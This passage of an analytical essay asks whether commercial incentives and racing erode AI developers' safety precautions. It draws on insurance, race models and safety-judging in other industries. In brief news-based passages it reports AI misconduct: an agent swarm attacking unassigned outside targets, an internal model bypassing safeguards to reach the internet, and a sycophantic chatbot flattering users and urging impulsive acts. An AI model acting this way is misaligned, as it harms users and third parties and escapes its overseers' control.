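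Insurers may value precautions that the developer would ignore. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of a fireproof house, which protects the neighbours as well as its owner. The owner gains nothing from protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits. Insurers selling AI policies also often run simulations to measure a model's error rate, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny executives cover for personal liability. That would give executives a direct stake in fixing the problem, but also a reason to discourage anyone from reporting it.

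A developer that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer monitors the developer closely and sets premiums according to the risk. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers underpriced risk to win business, or helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that this market took about 20 years to mature, and finds that it never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers make clients reduce risk rather than only price it.

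Insurers sell very little cover for AI catastrophes. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Cutting the risk by two percentage points on a policy of that size is worth $1 million, far less than the $1 billion cost of a delay. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover about $20 billion for one company at most. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters that people fear most from AI.

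Ordinary business insurance may soon cover less of the harm AI causes. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury from general liability cover when generative AI causes them, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected that such exclusions will cause uncertainty and disputes, and it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. Insurers are also creating new policies for AI. From January 2027, Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized American firms a policy for losses and claims that arise when an AI agent exceeds its authority or exposes data, according to The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New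 Risks*. Such policies may make businesses more careful about which agents they use, but they do not make a developer pay for a catastrophe.

Developers that cannot buy enough insurance have considered paying claims from investors' money. EconoFact, an economics publication, reports that Anthropic is using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This is worse for investors but perhaps better for safety, since the company bears the loss. By contrast, a government guarantee, which some industry officials have asked for, would leave developers paying for even less of the harm they might do, unless the government charged for it according to risk.

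Trout would instead require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they owned together. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from more demand for AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. He concedes a good deal to sceptics of the market, because he doubts that such an insurer would appear without government intervention.

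### Rewards for safety that nobody can see

If developers pay for little of the harm to strangers, their financial incentive to be safe depends more on the reward for being trusted. A customer choosing between two models can compare their prices and try them on its own tasks, but it can't easily tell that one developer spent an extra month investigating odd results. A year without accidents is also weak evidence that a developer has guarded against an unlikely danger. In economic models that Trout reviews, companies fall further short of the right level of care when customers can see less of a product's safety. Reputation can make up for some of this shortfall, but less so as competition increases.

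A careful developer's reputation also depends on how careless developers behave. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry and provoke sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Trout compares such an incident to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. This risk gives every developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it weakens the reward for its own caution, since customers and regulators might punish it for a rival's accident.

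Listing on the stock market may help a little. Gadinis expects public companies to reveal much more about themselves, partly because securities law requires it and partly because they want investors to trust them. But investors have to know how to use the information. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk by topic and tested whether companies' exposure to each kind of risk was reflected in their share returns. The results varied by kind of risk. The study measured exposure to risks in the news, so it doesn't show that investors punish a developer for a dangerous release.

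Share prices also move a lot for other reasons, so an executive would have trouble detecting the penalty for a skipped month of tests. By midday on 24 November 2026, Anthropic's shares had fallen almost 12% from the previous close, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a loss of about $120 billion, more than the entire harm in the worked example.

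### Which kinds of safety does the market reward?

Profit rewards safety most reliably when failures are frequent, customers suffer from them and the cause is obvious. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop its model from inventing figures, leaking a client's files or insulting the client's customers. It also has reason to avoid harming outsiders who can identify the developer and afford lawyers, such as publishers with a copyright claim.

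The incentive is much weaker for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the customer. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons doesn't benefit an ordinary business customer, and it will occasionally refuse a biologist's legitimate question. The incentive is also weak for testing for rare dangers and for securing a model that only the developer's staff can use. Safety research is a mixed case. The developer pays for it up front, and rivals can use many of the results without paying, so Trout expects companies to do too little of it.

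Amodei's argument is strongest when the same work protects customers and strangers. A method that keeps an agent within its instructions protects both the client's database and other people's computers. Even then, customers may stop paying for improvements too early. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority once in 10,000 tasks. A client that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has roughly a 10% chance of seeing this happen that year, and may consider that good enough. At the same rate, a developer whose agents perform ten million tasks a day would have about 1,000 such incidents daily.

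Slowing down is the kind of safety that profit is least likely to reward. Anthropic has called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He thinks the filing as a whole plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. At least the refusal to slow down alone may have a less damning explanation. In the model, a month's delay costs Anthropic more in lost customers and prevents less harm if a rival releases a similar AI system during that month.

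## Does competition make safety-minded companies take more risk?

The executive who refuses the extra month may expect to gain nothing herself. She may dislike the risk but believe that if her company waits, a rival with weaker safeguards will release first and everyone will be worse off.

### A race without money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) worked out this logic two years before OpenAI existed. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The outcome then depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

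A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The prize could be money, military power, or the chance to cure diseases.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, two teams compete without knowing how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. But it also accepts a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.5 points. The cut is still worth making, and the other team has the same incentive. Both stop at s = 0.75, where a further cut would lose as much as it gained.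 Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 25%, so both are worse off than with full precautions.

With n teams, the level at which they stop is s = µ/(e × n), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A higher µ makes the race safer, because capability then decides more of the outcome and skimping decides less. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ = 1.5:

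| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams take more risk when they know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak skimps more on safety to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the strongest always wins, but it cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by trying to catch up. The winner's safety level then equals its lead divided by e, up to 1, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions. This situation is uncomfortably close to Amodei's description of the industry, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, in which American developers are rarely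 more than a few months apart.

With lower enmity, however, as in the second row, public knowledge can be a little safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and µ is high, since a weak team is then less likely to win. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real µ and the teams in this game choose once and cannot bargain.

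Later researchers changed the rules of the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, safe developers pay for precautions in each round, and unsafe ones move faster. The risk of skipping precautions falls only on the developer that skips them, so the model fits a failed product better than a catastrophe that harms everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds directly on the 2013 game but lets developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. Sharing the profit should make losing the race less painful, much as lower enmity does.

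*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used human participants rather than a mathematical model. Participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Competition changed what a risk was worth to them, so they could take it without underestimating it. However, they were playing a simplified game, while a company also has to consider lawyers, regulators and its reputation.

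### Careful, but not in control

The rules of the 2013 game also cover a case that is not in the paper, in which a careful team has no enmity and cares only about avoiding disaster, while its single rival takes no precautions. With µ = 1.5 and full precautions, the careful team wins about 6% of the time, and disaster follows in the other 94%. If it halves its precautions, it wins 22% of the time and the total risk falls to 89%, so even an entirely unselfish team would cut its own safety in half.

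A greedy company may refuse the month's delay even without rivals, because delay costs it sales, as the delay model showed, whereas a company that fears only a careless rival would gladly take the month if every rival did too. Removing shareholders therefore would not end the race, since a nonprofit laboratory or a government could reason like the careful team. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival state.

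The need for capital brings the two motives together. A laboratory that wants to stay in front for unselfish reasons must buy as much computing power as its rivals, so it needs investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion from them when it went public. If a product ships late, it brings in less revenue, so the company can buy fewer computers and a rival gets ahead. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. When a delay risks both losses, an outsider who sees a company refuse to wait a month cannot tell which one it was trying to avoid.

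### Can one company start a race to the top?

Anthropic was founded on the idea that competition can also raise standards. Its chief executive gives his fullest account of this "race to the top" in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better if Anthropic explains the risks. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people mention it.

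In the delay model, this raises the reward for being trusted. Published methods also make precautions easier for everyone to take. But a company must stay near the front to have much influence, and that adds a strong competitor to the race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for leading.

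In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better practices. He thinks the better practices don't make up for the race to superintelligence, because he considers even the best current ones woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who says that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

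Cooperation is a more direct way to reduce the pressure to take risks. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat safety as a collective action problem, in which each company wants every company to be careful but fears being the only one. They argue that companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another, when everyone gains more from cooperation, and when mutual carelessness would hurt them all. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful while others cheat, and gains little by cheating while others are careful. The last two conditions look hard to meet in AI, where the lead can change within a few weeks.

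Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the usual argument that racing is in each side's interest whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing increases several dangers, that its rewards may be smaller than people assume, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The experiment gives the last point some support, since its participants responded to their opponents' earlier choices.

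### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the prospect of AI that automates AI research. It describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

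Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

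His plan had three steps, and Anthropic would take only the first on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that any real slowing depended on others. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pause commitment from its safety framework.

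Rivals praised the essay but committed to little. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not slow the race inside the laboratories. Altman's promise is perhaps the best recent example of a race to the top, though admitting evaluators slows a company much less than postponing a training run. Mowshowitz says neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised.

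Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

OpenAI did slow down alone that September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause came after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, and that OpenAI said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious company would not fall behind.

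In November, Pachocki proposed limits that no developer would cross until it could monitor its models better. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not say what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, and that Pachocki conceded this showed competitors where it stood. In the 2013 game, such openness usually increases the danger. But the teams in that game cannot make agreements, and real companies that agreed on a limit could hardly enforce it without knowing how close each of them was to it.

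On 30 November, Anthropic took some steps to slow down on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The shorter wait is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with a company wanting credit for caution without slowing down much.

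Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the delay. The blogger still believes some delay took place, because the prospectus mentioned one and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

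### Who could change the payoffs?

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. A law requiring every developer to take the month would remove the executive's argument, since no domestic rival could use the time to overtake her. Foreign rivals still could, which is why his plan has a third step.

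Antitrust law also restricts voluntary agreements between competitors, and Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse", and The American Conservative argues that pacing would protect large companies from newcomers. Both suspicions are reasonable, because pacing helps the companies that are already ahead. But a company seeking only protection would have little reason to ask, as Amodei also does, for AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness and for states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

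### Is it convenient to believe that one must stay in front?

Company leaders who believe that a less careful rival would otherwise win can see the profitable course as their duty. People readily accept conclusions that suit them, which is reason enough to examine this belief. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that he was not worried enough to delay going public, and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei has called Anthropic a "most responsible player", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Leaders of other companies may well think the same of theirs, but at most one company can be the most careful.

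People with no shares in an AI company have also found the pressure to race plausible. Armstrong and his colleagues at an Oxford research institute derived it from a game-theoretic model in 2013. Their work supports the claim that competition erodes precautions, but it doesn't establish whether a particular company should try to lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with the companies on that question. The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown doesn't settle his motives. Anthropic was ahead when he made it, so slowing everyone down would have preserved its position, but a sincere leader in the 2013 model can also take more precautions as its lead grows.

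A team that misjudges its rival can make disaster more likely. The careful team in the earlier example halved its precautions because it thought its rival took none. If the rival's safety level is actually 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, whereas full precautions would have kept it to 39%. Testing its own AI, however carefully, would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is about the rival.

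A company with good reasons for believing that coming second is dangerous would revise that belief as the evidence changed. When OpenAI pauses its training or lets in outside evaluators, Anthropic should consider coming second somewhat less dangerous, and OpenAI should do the same when Anthropic delays. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice that it couldn't.

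## What do other industries show about judges with a financial stake?

Other industries have let people with a financial stake judge safety for decades, and researchers have checked some of those judgements against the facts. Careers and large sums were at risk, unlike in most of the laboratory experiments on bias. In the strongest study, a regulator in western India let economists change who chose and paid the judge at about half of a group of factories.

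### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions on three visits and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

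The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. At a randomly selected half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, initially 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits. If the repeats were chosen independently, an auditor who falsified ten measurements would have about a 90% chance of having at least one checked. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closest to the colleges' earned more.

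The other factories kept the old system, and near the end of the trial the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of them. The colleges found 44% of readings over the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only about 16%. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The gap between auditors and colleges in the share of readings within the limit was about five percentage points under the new system, down from 29 under the old one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

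The factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. It reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories.

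Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much the choice of auditor mattered compared with the fee or the repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the reward for accuracy began, which suggests that the reward had its own effect. The trial also reveals little about honest bias, because an auditor who writes down a figure just below the limit without taking a measurement knows it is made up, unlike an executive who sincerely believes that odd test results are noise.

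### Drug trials with sound methods and favourable results

Clinical trials are a better place to look for subtler bias, because researchers can compare both the design quality and the results of trials with different sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

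Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harms, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

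The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that the standard checks miss some of the bias. A company can influence a trial before it starts, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, and it can leave a disappointing result unpublished. Similarly, an AI developer could run every safety test correctly but choose tests that its model was likely to pass.

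Sponsored trials may produce more favourable results even without bias, if companies mainly pay for trials they already have good reason to expect will succeed. But this does not explain why conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

More recent data show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. All these trials had some industry money, so the comparison cannot show what independent researchers would have found.

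Some fields show no clear effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found an association with sponsorship and six did not, but only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so this evidence is weak. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 reached a positive conclusion, compared with seven of the 11 that declared independent funding. This difference is proportionally about as large as in the Cochrane review, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

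### Two agencies rating the same bond

Bond ratings allow a comparison of two judges of the same thing, which avoids the problem that companies may sponsor only promising drugs. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and for many years investors paid for the grades. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

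*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a generous grade. A general relaxation of S&P's standards would probably have raised other ratings too.

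The evidence suggests that issuer payment made ratings more generous in the 1970s, but it may also have made them more useful. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, ratings from agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings from agencies paid by investors. S&P may have been too harsh before, and issuers may have shared more information with an agency they were paying.

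The agencies' later record is worse. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's, accused of inflating the ratings of securities backed by home loans, both settled with the US government over their part in the financial crisis. Moody's employees told congressional hearings that the company pushed them to focus on revenue and market share after it listed on the stock market. This testimony is suggestive at best, because people often blame management after a disaster.

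Griffin and Tang, whose research Duflo and colleagues cite, provide firmer evidence from inside a single rating agency. They compared two teams that judged complex securities built from pools of debt. The internal surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than those of the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore already had the better estimate, and an AI company that overrules its safety team's warnings could be in the same position.

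### Nursing homes under different owners

A biased rating does not necessarily lead to harm. Research on American nursing homes measures harm directly, though it covers how owners run a business rather than how they judge risk. About 70% of these homes operate for profit, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. Private equity firms, which buy companies hoping to resell them at a profit, owned less than 1% of skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

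*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11%, which would turn 100 deaths into 111. The study used patient records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Private equity homes already had healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have understated the problem, and the researchers used a statistical technique to separate the effect of the home from differences between patients. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, which helps to explain the deaths.

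Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that the study mainly compared private equity homes with other for-profit homes. The study therefore shows that profit-seeking owners can produce very different results, perhaps because some want their returns sooner, but it does not show that nonprofit homes are safer. Gupta and colleagues describe the effects as nuanced, with harm to a subset of patients. For AI companies, who the investors are and how quickly they want their money back may matter as much as whether the company seeks profit.

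### Schedule pressure at Boeing

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) follows a single safety decision from the first warning to the accident, which none of these studies did. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. It had decided that pilots of earlier 737s should not need simulator training to fly the MAX, which would save its customers money. The new aircraft's larger engines affected its stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots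 respond within four seconds.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied partly on Boeing employees to check Boeing's work. Four of these employees knew about the ten-second result, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed. Another asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor, and a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS in both crashes.

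In 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. One of the managers, chief engineer Michael Teal, did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020). Boeing had given him restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. No evidence shows that the reward changed his decisions, and his ignorance looks more like poor management than greed or wishful thinking.

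There is broader evidence of pressure at Boeing. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, testified that when he told a manager the military would halt production over safety problems like those he was seeing, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson was concerned about the quality of work on the production line, not MCAS.

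The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after two disasters, looking back for the causes. Most large engineering projects have deadlines, so investigators would probably find pressure at successful ones too. Other failures also contributed, possibly including maintenance problems at the airlines. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee accepted that some failures to pass on information did not break those rules. This is arguably the strongest criticism of the arrangement, because employees could follow the rules and still leave the FAA uninformed.

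A judge without a financial stake can still lean towards the company, as the flat-fee agents did in the laboratory. The FAA had no shares in Boeing, but its managers sometimes sided with the company against their own technical experts. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, many said senior leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals.

### Why is flying still so safe?

Aviation is also the best evidence that profit doesn't inevitably ruin safety. Manufacturers and airlines compete fiercely, yet commercial flying has become very safe. When two planes of a new model crashed within five months, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered it extraordinary because safety had improved so much over the previous two decades.

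A crash is hard to hide, and most of the victims are usually the industry's own customers. Government investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia, who did not work for Boeing, examined the two MAX crashes in detail. Regulators could also ground aircraft and stop companies from operating. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and China, the European Union and Canada were among those that had already done so. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months later. The European Union had banned Lion Air, the airline in the first crash, from 2007 to 2016. The FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

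Even these checks were slow. The MAX kept flying for almost five months after the first crash, and regulators grounded it only after the second. Aviation's record does show that companies can make money and be very safe when outsiders can find out what went wrong and keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from commercial incentives and how much from regulation or better engineering.

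### Which findings carry over to AI?

The industries differ most in how an outsider can discover that a judge was wrong.

| What is being judged | Who judges it | What can reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Factory emissions | An auditor | A second measurement, typically about ten days later in the trial |
| A drug or device | Researchers with a sponsor | Independent trials |
| A bond | A rating agency | A default |
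| An aircraft design | The manufacturer's staff and the regulator | Tests, incidents and crash investigations |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe | The developer | Perhaps only the catastrophe |

The problem of choosing one's own judge is the one that applies most easily to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators. If a developer selects its evaluators, pays them and can replace them, the evaluators have much the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors had under the old system. Professional certificates alone would not fix this. A central fund could pay evaluators instead, and an outside body could assign them. A second team could also repeat some of the tests of what a model can do. Developers release few major models each year, so this team could check all of them.

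The drug trials suggest that this would not be enough if the developer still chose which dangers to test for. Someone without a stake in the launch would need a say in that choice. Boeing's experience also shows the risk of asking a company's own employees to act for a regulator, since they may fear for their jobs or not pass on what they know.

The size of these effects does not apply to AI safety judgements. The Gujarat trial does not imply that independent evaluators would remove most of the error from them, because the colleges could measure the same emissions as the auditors, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe this way. The trial also depended on a regulator that could punish violations the auditors reported, and evaluators who can only advise a developer have no such backing.

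AI developers can learn from accidents the way aviation does only for the more frequent and visible failures. For rare catastrophes, they have to learn from smaller incidents, and that depends on what people write down. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS forced down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches, so the next crew took off without knowing that the switches had solved the problem.

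## What do AI developers' own decisions show?

AI developers have published accounts of several of their safety decisions, including some that went badly. A decision shows how a company weighs safety against money only if the two conflict and the people deciding know it. A company that withdraws a faulty product may be protecting both safety and revenue, and an executive who launches a product without being told about odd test results hasn't shown how she weighs money against risk. Caution is also stronger evidence when it comes before any public harm, since most companies slow down once customers and state attorneys general start asking questions. Few of the known decisions meet all these conditions.

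### A launch that some testers doubted

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. The company launched because of the positive signals from users. It began correcting the model three days later, withdrew the update, and admitted that launching had been "the wrong call".

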